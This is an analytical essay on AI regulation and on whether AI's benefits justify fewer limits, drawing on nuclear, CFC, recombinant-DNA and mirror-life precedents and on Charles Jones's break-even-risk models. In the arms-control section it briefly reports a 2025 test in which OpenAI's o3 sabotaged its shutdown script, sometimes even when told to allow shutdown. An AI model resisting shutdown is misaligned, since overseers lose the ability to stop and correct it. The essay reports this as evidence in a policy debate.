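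The government's arrangement for early access to new models began as a very light limit. In May Trump postponed an order on reviewing them because he did not want "anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead. The version Trump signed on 2 June, Ferguson writes, asks companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. A company that agrees loses at most a month of sales. Ten days later the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. AI's benefits did not stop a government that opposes robust regulation from taking two useful products away from customers for almost three weeks.

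Chinese leaders speak more favourably of limits. In Shenzhen Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but exempts technology that is already public and foreigners who use Chinese AI through a website or app. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling AI services to foreigners while sharing less of the underlying technology. Like the American chip controls, the proposed rules would restrict what other countries can obtain and would not limit what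 China itself may build.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promotes AI's benefits and warns of its dangers in the same speech. He said in November that AI could "transform healthcare, create good jobs and drive growth", but that it might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four aims:

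- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Disclosure and outside checks would take almost nothing away from users. The demand for human control could take away much more, since it might rule out a very capable system that nobody knew how to stop. But Burnham has not said what test such a system would have to pass. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law. That makes sense for a government that fears the danger but expects to lose out if it acts alone.

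António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argues that limits help people to benefit from AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments in November to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If he is right, step 4 is backwards, because governments that want the benefits should also want the limits. Aviation supports his argument, since few people would fly if crashes were common, but many people still dread nuclear energy even though it is among the most strictly regulated industries.

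The Paris Call, which France issued on 9 November, opens with AI's benefits. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes responsible development and reliable AI as "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress" and aims to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States or China. The companies promised to have ways of shutting their systems down. But the signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. Governments whose main goal is to get more people using AI have little reason to set a deadline for companies to make their systems safe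 or stop.

### What companies stand to lose

Only governments buy nuclear weapons, so cancelling a warhead disappoints a contractor and perhaps a town that depends on the factory. A strict limit on AI would take a product away from hundreds of millions of customers and cost investors a great deal of expected income.

Ferguson considers what would happen if four large American technology companies spent between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over the next five years, much of it borrowed. To earn a 10 percent return on $9 trillion, they would need $900 billion in profit a year, which implies about $2.7 trillion in revenue. AI earns far less than that today. Investors are therefore relying on promised benefits that a limit on development would delay or prevent. In November Anthropic listed its shares in a record $81.3 billion offering, so many more people now have a financial interest in its growth.

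The AI industry spends some of its money on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year. It argues that AI rules would "stifle innovation" and let China take the lead. Such spending does not always succeed. In December 2025 another group, Building America's Future, ran advertisements urging Congress to ban state laws on AI. Congress did not pass the ban, partly because Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, opposed it. State legislators have since introduced about 370 measures on AI, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers.

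The heads of AI companies disagree about restraint. In January, Amodei called AI a "glittering prize" that would be hard to restrain. In September, he said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. The heads of Meta and the AI chip designer Nvidia want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Also in September, Trump gathered some executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

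Calling for a slowdown while racing ahead isn't necessarily hypocritical. In the table, countries that expect 4 percentage points of risk from each builder would like everyone to stop, but each would lose by stopping alone. Companies can be in the same position, but one near the front also has a selfish reason to want a slowdown, because its rivals would have less chance to overtake it. Anthropic clearly cares who is ahead, since in May it urged American policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China.

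### The dispute over arms control

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. Dodge and Hochberg say the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that makes this charge. They argue that negotiators can count missiles and agree on a maximum, but that AI is a general ability with uses throughout the economy. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find nothing different about it. They also expect China to cheat on a treaty while American courts hold the United States to its promises. They think China wants a treaty because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down.

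Some opponents of an AI treaty would rather keep advanced chips, software and expertise from China and other hostile states while the United States develops AI as fast as it can. They cite chip smuggling and the rental of restricted chips through cloud services as signs that nobody could enforce a treaty, but their own policy depends on controlling the same chips without China's cooperation.

They also describe a 2025 test in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. If behaviour like this is a serious danger in more capable systems, some of the danger comes from American models, and denying chips to China will not reduce that part.

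Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, agrees that China is behind but thinks this makes an agreement more urgent. Soviet leaders were not ready to discuss limits on their missiles until they had caught up, but he argues that China has reason to negotiate now because it is vulnerable to an American cyberattack. He thinks the United States should want an agreement too, because a frightened China might seize control of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. He adds that America's debts and its war with Iran have left it in no position for another arms race.

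He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance of AI to stop others from obtaining models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found a flaw in a respected operating system that no one had noticed for 27 years. He also wants the leading companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because they "are not a consumer product". Unlike most supporters of limits, he openly asks people to give up some of AI's everyday benefits.

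Timing is a problem for Ferguson's plan. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took years to negotiate. His plan would also have China accept limits while the United States is ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, argue that a rival will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

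AI's general-purpose nature is a good reason not to count AI models as if they were missiles, but it doesn't settle this dispute, because governments can also agree on how they use AI, as Biden and Xi did over nuclear launches. The deeper disagreement is about the danger. Dodge and Hochberg mainly fear that China will win the race, so they see every delay as a loss, while Ferguson fears that the race itself could end in humanity's destruction. They would therefore disagree about a treaty even if inspectors could verify it perfectly.

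### How nuclear benefits paid for restraint

Benefits can be a reason to refuse limits, but a government can also offer them to another in return for accepting limits. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in farming, medicine and electricity generation. Under his Atoms for Peace programme, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully. The agency he proposed became the International Atomic Energy Agency, though it mostly inspected nuclear material instead of distributing it.

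Some countries broke the spirit of these promises. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that programmes like Atoms for Peace spread dual-use technology to countries determined to turn it into weapons.

The evidence is mixed on whether civil nuclear technology leads countries to seek weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation for *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes. But Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek the bomb. He argues that such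 programmes make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give a government more to lose from sanctions.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, made the exchange more formal. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed its members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

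South Korea shows how the exchange could work. In the early 1970s it was secretly trying to build a bomb and planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. It also needed foreign reactors and loans for its electricity supply. Canada would sell it a reactor only if it joined the treaty, which it did in 1975. The United States threatened to withhold financing for another reactor, and South Korea cancelled the French plant the following year. The United States also raised doubts about whether it would keep protecting South Korea militarily, which may have mattered more than the reactors.

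President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is hard to say how much the treaty's benefits contributed to this success, because some governments had powerful allies, and others did not want a bomb or could not afford one.

Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that kept their promise not to build weapons feel cheated. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons nearly sixty years after the treaty was signed. After India's 1974 test, the main suppliers tightened their controls on nuclear exports, and poorer countries complained that this broke the treaty's promise to share civilian nuclear technology. In 2008 the same suppliers allowed nuclear trade with India, although India had built a bomb and never signed the treaty.

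### Repeating the exchange with AI

Hatz describes two proposals that would use AI's benefits in a similar way. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), modelled on Eisenhower's programme, members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely and keeping essential inputs such as chips from non-members. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) go further and revive the 1946 idea of international control over the technology itself. They argue that governments have to deal with stability, risk and the distribution of benefits together, and admit that countries would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty.

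The table shows how sharing the benefits of AI could persuade a country not to build it. Suppose one country builds and a second is deciding whether to, and both believe that each builder adds 4 percentage points of risk. The second country gets −5 if it builds and −7 if it holds back, so it builds. If the first country shares growth and medicine worth 5 points, the second gets −2 by holding back, so it does better to accept. But it is still worse off than if neither had built, and worse off than the first country, which gets +2 if it loses nothing by sharing. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have a similar complaint. If neither country believes in the risk, the second gets +2 by accepting the shared benefits and +3 by building, so it builds despite the offer.

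A supplier also needs to be able to cut off a buyer that breaks its promise. Canada could refuse to deliver a reactor, but nobody can take back a downloaded AI model, and ordinary chips keep working after they are delivered. Suppliers would keep this ability if they offered AI as an online service or sold chips that need a regularly renewed licence. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include such licences in their plan for a global "Compute Pause Button", though they acknowledge that some of the necessary hardware is not ready.

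A country that gave up its own AI programme for access to American models would also have reason to worry about losing that access. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, even though no one had violated a treaty. At the November summit in Barbados where Guterres spoke, participants proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. The country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Countries that want this may not accept access to models that another country controls.

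Competition between suppliers also makes it harder to demand promises in exchange for AI. Few countries could export reactors in 1968, but anyone can now download capable Chinese models without promising anything. Suppliers could still offer something scarcer, such as early access to the best systems or large amounts of computing power. They would also need to agree not to undercut each other's conditions, as nuclear suppliers eventually did.

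In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" that would reward companies as well as countries. Its members, leading states and companies, would make military AI easy to tell from civilian AI, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. The plan uses the commercial interests that usually work against limits, but it would not slow the development of more capable systems, and humans can lose control of civilian systems too.

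Shared benefits are least likely to persuade the United States and China, which can build the most advanced AI themselves, but sharing might still make the loser of a race less afraid. Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the ways to discourage a country from attacking a rival's AI projects. If China believed it would receive medicines and growth from American superintelligence, it would have less reason to sabotage the project or race to finish first. But it would have to trust the United States to share after winning, and in 1946 the Soviet Union refused to rely on an American promise to give up the bomb later.

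## Useful technologies that were limited, and what made that possible

Technologies can be limited even when their benefits are large. Governments or scientists have restricted nuclear explosions for digging and mining, nuclear power, the gases that once cooled refrigerators, early genetic engineering and, most recently, work towards mirror-image bacteria, which nobody has made. Most of these limits meant giving up little, because the benefits were small, replaceable or only delayed, but limiting nuclear power meant giving up a great deal.

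### Digging and mining with nuclear bombs

The Suez crisis of 1956 led Harold Brown, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, to wonder whether nuclear bombs could dig a new canal. A year later the US Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare, whose supporters hoped that nuclear explosions would be cheaper than ordinary digging and gas drilling. In *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?*, Pell (2023) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller told Alaskans to "just drop us a card" if their mountain was in the wrong place.

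The digging projects never got past test craters in Nevada. The first plan for a harbour in Alaska called for detonating five thermonuclear bombs 48 kilometres from an Inupiat village. The villagers knew about the fallout from Castle Bravo and organised against the plan. The commission's own studies then confirmed that radioactivity could pass from lichen to caribou and then to the people who ate the caribou. A canal through Panama would have taken about 250 explosions with a total force equal to 120 million tons of TNT, according to *The Nuclear Testing Program*. Up to 30,000 people might have had to leave their homes. The 1963 test ban also forbade explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders.

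The gas tests were more successful technically. The first, in New Mexico in 1967, increased the flow of gas by a factor of six to eight, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that nobody could filter out. Companies paid most of the cost of two more tests in Colorado and never sold any of the gas. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) reports that engineers reduced the public's expected radiation exposure to less than 1 percent of natural background. Americans still would not accept a product with any added radioactivity, and the method would have paid off only with hundreds of wells. Plowshare ended in the 1970s because it lacked public and congressional support, according to NNSS (2023), which runs the old Nevada test site.

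The Soviet Union persisted longer, setting off 122 nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988 to try out 13 uses. More than half of the explosions either helped geologists map rock deep underground or made caverns in salt for storing liquid fuel from gas fields. Nordyke considers a few of the uses valuable, such as sealing four gas wells that had burst out of control. But almost half of the salt caverns at two sites failed, and water leaking into such caverns can carry radioactive material out.

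When negotiators met in Geneva in 1994 to draft a ban on all nuclear tests, China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes the Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, as saying that a populous country short of energy could not "abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". Opponents answered that an explosive for digging is essentially the same device as a bomb, so an exception would give weapons laboratories an excuse to keep working; India had already called its 1974 test peaceful.

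In February 1996 Iran proposed that members of the test ban treaty could approve a peaceful nuclear explosion by a four-fifths vote. Several governments liked the idea because they expected no request ever to pass. Support collapsed after campaigners pointed out that laboratories could still design new devices to prepare a request. Canada told the Conference on Disarmament (1996) that it rejected the whole concept of peaceful nuclear explosions, but it worked out the compromise that China accepted. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. A review conference may consider allowing peaceful ones, but every country there would have to agree, and every member would then have to agree again to amend the treaty. The treaty has not yet entered into force (World Nuclear Association, *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*), but no country is known to have carried out a peaceful explosion since 1988.

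China was defending promised benefits, as opponents of limits on AI often do. Its argument failed largely because two countries had spent decades looking for those benefits and had found few. Also, no rule could permit the peaceful devices and still stop the military ones, and governments gave up very little by banning both.

### Nuclear power after three accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody is known to have died from it, but the US regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans. The accident explains only part of the decline in American reactor building, since rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had nearly ended orders for new reactors by the mid-1970s.

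The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and a UN-backed study later projected up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed. Italians voted against nuclear power the following year. After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months. Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012, though it later restarted some.

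Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, two climate scientists, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, chiefly coal, would otherwise have generated the electricity, and multiplied the amount generated by the number of deaths each fuel causes per unit. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that the proper comparison was with renewable energy and more efficient use of electricity. Their objection is reasonable for decisions made today, but wind and solar power were far too expensive to replace reactors on that scale in the 1970s and 1980s, so coal is the better comparison for most of the period.

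The figure of 1.84 million deaths measures the benefit of reactors that ran, so it doesn't show how much harm came from limiting them. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha came closer to measuring that harm for Germany. They used hourly records from power stations to estimate what would have happened if the reactors that Germany closed after Fukushima had kept running, and found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. A 2019 version of their study estimated that air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The version they published in 2022 estimated the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from such deaths.

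Defenders of the phase-out reply that Germany burned much less coal at the end of the decade than at the start, because wind and solar power grew so fast. Both claims can be true, since Germany would have burned even less coal if it had kept the reactors. A stronger reply is that the decision to close the reactors helped win political support for renewable energy, an effect that no study of power stations can measure.

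The estimate also leaves open how much an avoided accident is worth. Suppose a serious one would cost Germany €200 billion, somewhat more than Japan expects to pay for Fukushima. A phase-out that cost €5 billion a year would be worth it only if the eight closed reactors would otherwise have had such an accident about every 40 years, or once in 320 years of combined operation. The world's power reactors have had two accidents on that scale in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation. Unless the German reactors were far more dangerous than average, closing them early probably did more harm than good.

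The German case shows that governments will sometimes give up a large benefit. It is also a warning to supporters of restraint, because a limit imposed after a frightening event can cause more deaths than it prevents. Most of those deaths can't be traced to the limit, because no doctor can tell which patients would have lived if a reactor had stayed open.

### The gases that destroyed ozone

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930 American chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers later used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

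In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any damage to the ozone layer. Other propellants were cheap, so the ban cost little.

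Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, largely stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely. It resumed in 1986, when rules seemed likely again. The expectation of a limit helped produce the substitutes that made the limit affordable.

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established what caused the loss, though aircraft measurements that same month strongly implicated chlorine. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. Rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes, and members restricted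 trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that self-interest made the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs possible. American officials had estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits more than a hundred times its cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer. They thought the benefits of cutting CFCs would exceed the costs even if no other country did the same. A government that expects this has no reason to fear that rivals will gain by cheating.

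Countries have since eliminated about 99 percent of the substances that the Montreal Protocol originally controlled, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Researchers can detect violations by sampling the air, without inspectors. In 2018 they found that somebody was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

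### A pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

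In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or genes from tumour viruses. No accident had happened, and the signatories had no evidence that one would. As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger. Researchers would do the riskier experiments in sealed laboratories and use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The group also agreed not to do a few of the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed the rules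 within a few years as experience and experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

Genetic engineering later produced enormous benefits. Scientists used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982. The pause delayed such benefits, probably not by much, but did not prevent them. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, had signed the letter and came to regret it as an overreaction. He may have been right that the danger was small, but scientists did not know that in 1974, and the pause gave them time to think while doing little harm.

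The circumstances were unusually favourable to a pause. Only a few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most depended on government grants. No company had yet built a business on it. Berg and his colleagues could also say what would end the pause, because they had a plausible way of containing the bacteria.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life almost always uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror bacteria, which would consist entirely of such molecules, do not exist. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10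 to 30 years.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called on researchers not to create mirror life. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes the 299-page technical report behind their warning. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria could not attack them. If mirror bacteria escaped, they might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

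The benefits of mirror bacteria appear small. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) names one main use, growing mirror molecules cheaply, as drug companies use ordinary bacteria to make insulin. It adds that better chemical methods could probably supply enough of these molecules for medicine without the bacteria. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that studies mirror proteins, said in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the debate is easier than for most technologies because the molecules are useful and fairly safe, while the bacteria are dangerous and not very useful.

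Some research on useful molecules still brings mirror bacteria closer. The hardest decision is whether to allow the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror version could make medicines cheaply, but it would also be an essential component of a mirror bacterium. Some scientists want to forbid it, while others consider it a useful tool that is still far from a living cell. Oehm wants the limit set well before the final step toward a mirror bacterium, because overstepping a later limit even slightly could put the world at risk.

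Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. WHO agrees that a few antibiotics would work, but says protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. At a 2025 workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants disagreed about how serious the threat was, and one pointed out that much of the evidence needed to assess it is missing. Researchers can test parts of both arguments by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making a mirror organism.

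Even so, support for a limit has grown quickly. In 2026 *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for "red lines" and a global forum. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly stated that mirror organisms should never be created. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium and that two American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at mirror organisms.

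Binding rules are further off. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises that could prepare the way for regulation. Its Mirror Life Policy Working Group, whose co-chairs include the heads of the European Research Council and a Chinese research institute, was still preparing recommendations in mid-2026. In July, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on selling long pieces of mirror DNA were still only ideas. The restraint has held so far, but nobody has had much reason to break it. A better test will come when someone is close to making a mirror ribosome and expects to earn money from it.

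### Comparing the cases

The table compares the five cases by conditions that might explain why people accepted a limit. It also includes fossil fuels, where limits came late and remain weak.

| Technology | Demonstrated harm before the limit? | Substitutes? | Could people keep the benefits and limit the danger? | Number of producers | Benefit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Some radioactive leaks | Yes, ordinary digging and drilling | No | Two large programmes | Small |
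| Nuclear power in Germany | Yes, in other countries | Yes, but partly coal | Partly, through safety rules | A few power companies | Large |
| CFCs | Partly; the cause was not yet certain | Yes for sprays; later for refrigerators | Not without substitutes | A small number of chemical companies | Small |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Few | Yes, through containment | A small number of laboratories | A short delay |
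| Mirror bacteria | No | Probably, chemical methods | Yes, mostly | None yet | Probably small |
| Fossil fuels | Yes | Expensive until recently | Only at high cost | Very many | Very large |

Technologies were sometimes limited before anyone had demonstrated harm. Biologists paused their experiments on that basis, and so far they have held back from creating mirror life. Demonstrated harm was also not enough to guarantee limits. Scientists knew by the 1990s that burning fossil fuels was warming the planet, and doctors had known for much longer that coal smoke kills. But coal, oil and gas supplied most of the world's energy, and alternatives cost more. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50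 percent higher than in 1990. Governments have found stronger limits easier to adopt as solar and wind power have become cheap.

Many of the same governments signed the ozone treaty and delayed action on climate change, so how much they cared about the environment cannot be the main reason for the difference. A better explanation is how much they stood to lose from a limit. In every case in the table except German nuclear power, people accepted a strict limit when they expected to lose little from it.

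This pattern deserves only modest confidence. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially when several usually occur together. Five of the six are included because someone imposed or proposed a limit, but a fair test would start from every useful technology that people have tried to restrict, including forgotten attempts. Hindsight also affects the entries. CFCs look easy to replace now, but in 1980 their manufacturers said they were not, and genetic engineering looks safe now because nothing terrible happened.

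### Which conditions AI meets

A ban on all AI would resemble a ban on fossil fuels. AI has hundreds of millions of users, many companies and research groups produce it, and much of what it does has no equally cheap substitute. There has also been no demonstrated AI catastrophe to overcome resistance to a ban. If the pattern from earlier technologies holds, such a ban has almost no chance.

Narrower limits on AI meet more of the conditions. Audits and incident reports leave AI's benefits in place, much as the rules after Asilomar left biologists free to work, and they apply to a few frontier companies. For some uses, such as reading mammograms, specialised software is also a substitute for more capable general systems.

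A ban on superintelligence is harder to classify. As with mirror bacteria, nobody has built it, the danger is a prediction, and people could keep the useful technology that already exists. Few companies could build it soon. But biologists expected little benefit from mirror bacteria, and nobody is known to be trying to make them. People expect far more benefit from superintelligence, and companies are already competing to build it while governments worry about falling behind.

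Berg and his colleagues could resume their research within months because weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories offered a plausible way to contain the danger. Nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence, so a temporary pause that lasted until someone found one might go on for years, and more of the promised benefits would be lost each year.

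## How large a risk AI's benefits could justify

Step 5 of the argument is that fewer limits on AI are justified. AI's benefits are a reason against any limit that takes them away, but they can justify only a limited risk. A technology's break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which its expected harm equals its expected benefits. If the true probability is higher, people are better off without the technology.

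Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has done much of the research on how large a risk AI's benefits could justify. In a talk summarised by Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series, he contrasted AI with nuclear technology because AI combines a risk of extinction with "incredible potential benefits". The break-even risk, the largest that a technology's benefits could justify, is zero for a weapon that makes nobody richer or healthier, unless it prevents wars, as supporters of nuclear deterrence believe. The break-even risk for AI is above zero, but estimates range from about 2 percent to 97 percent.

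### Ten times the income

A simplified example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose AI would either immediately multiply everyone's income by ten or kill everyone. Suppose also that death is worth zero and a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, where one unit is the value of a year's spending at today's level. The 6 comes from Jones. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies about $250,000 for each remaining year, or roughly six times what an average American spends in a year.

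The answer depends on how much better life becomes as people get richer. One common formula for the value of a year is 6 + ln c, where c is income as a multiple of today's and ln is the natural logarithm. At ten times today's income, a year is worth 6 + 2.3 = 8.3 units. If the probability of catastrophe is p, developing AI gives an expected (1 − p) × 8.3 units a year, compared with 6 without it. The two are equal when:

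p = 1 − 6 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 28 percent

Another common formula is 7 − 1/c. It also gives 6 units at today's income, but only 6.9 at ten times that income. The break-even risk is then 1 − 6 ÷ 6.9, or about 13 percent.

Under the first formula, every doubling of income adds about 0.7 units, however rich people already are. Under the second, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, so no income can make a year worth more than 7. Even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 1 − 6 ÷ 7, or 14.3 percent. Jones (2025) illustrates the idea in slides for a talk by saying that we do not need a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone.

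### From one third to 2 percent

Jones's own models are more realistic because people can stop using AI, and incomes grow even without it. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People can stop at any time and keep the income they have reached.

At the start, another year of AI raises incomes by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Because a year of life is worth six times a year's spending, that risk is equivalent to losing about 6 percent of income. The gain is larger, so people should continue using AI. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra income, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's spending. With the logarithmic formula, this takes 40 years, by which time incomes have risen 55-fold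 and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. With the second formula, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, they should never start, even under the logarithmic formula. The yearly loss is then equivalent to about 12 percent of income, more than AI adds. Jones says he made up both danger figures for illustration, so the model mainly shows how sharply the answer changes with small differences in the assumptions.

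His second model has a single all-or-nothing risk at the start. The table shows the largest risk worth taking in each case. Economists use gamma to describe how quickly extra income loses value. A gamma of 1 gives the logarithmic formula, and a gamma of 2 gives 7 − 1/c.

| Gamma | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited income at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
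| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a gamma of 2, unlimited income justifies a risk of 7.1 percent, half of the 14.3 percent in the illustration. The figure is lower because Jones assumes that incomes would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. That growth would eventually provide about half of the same gain, so a fair estimate of AI's benefits has to leave that half out.

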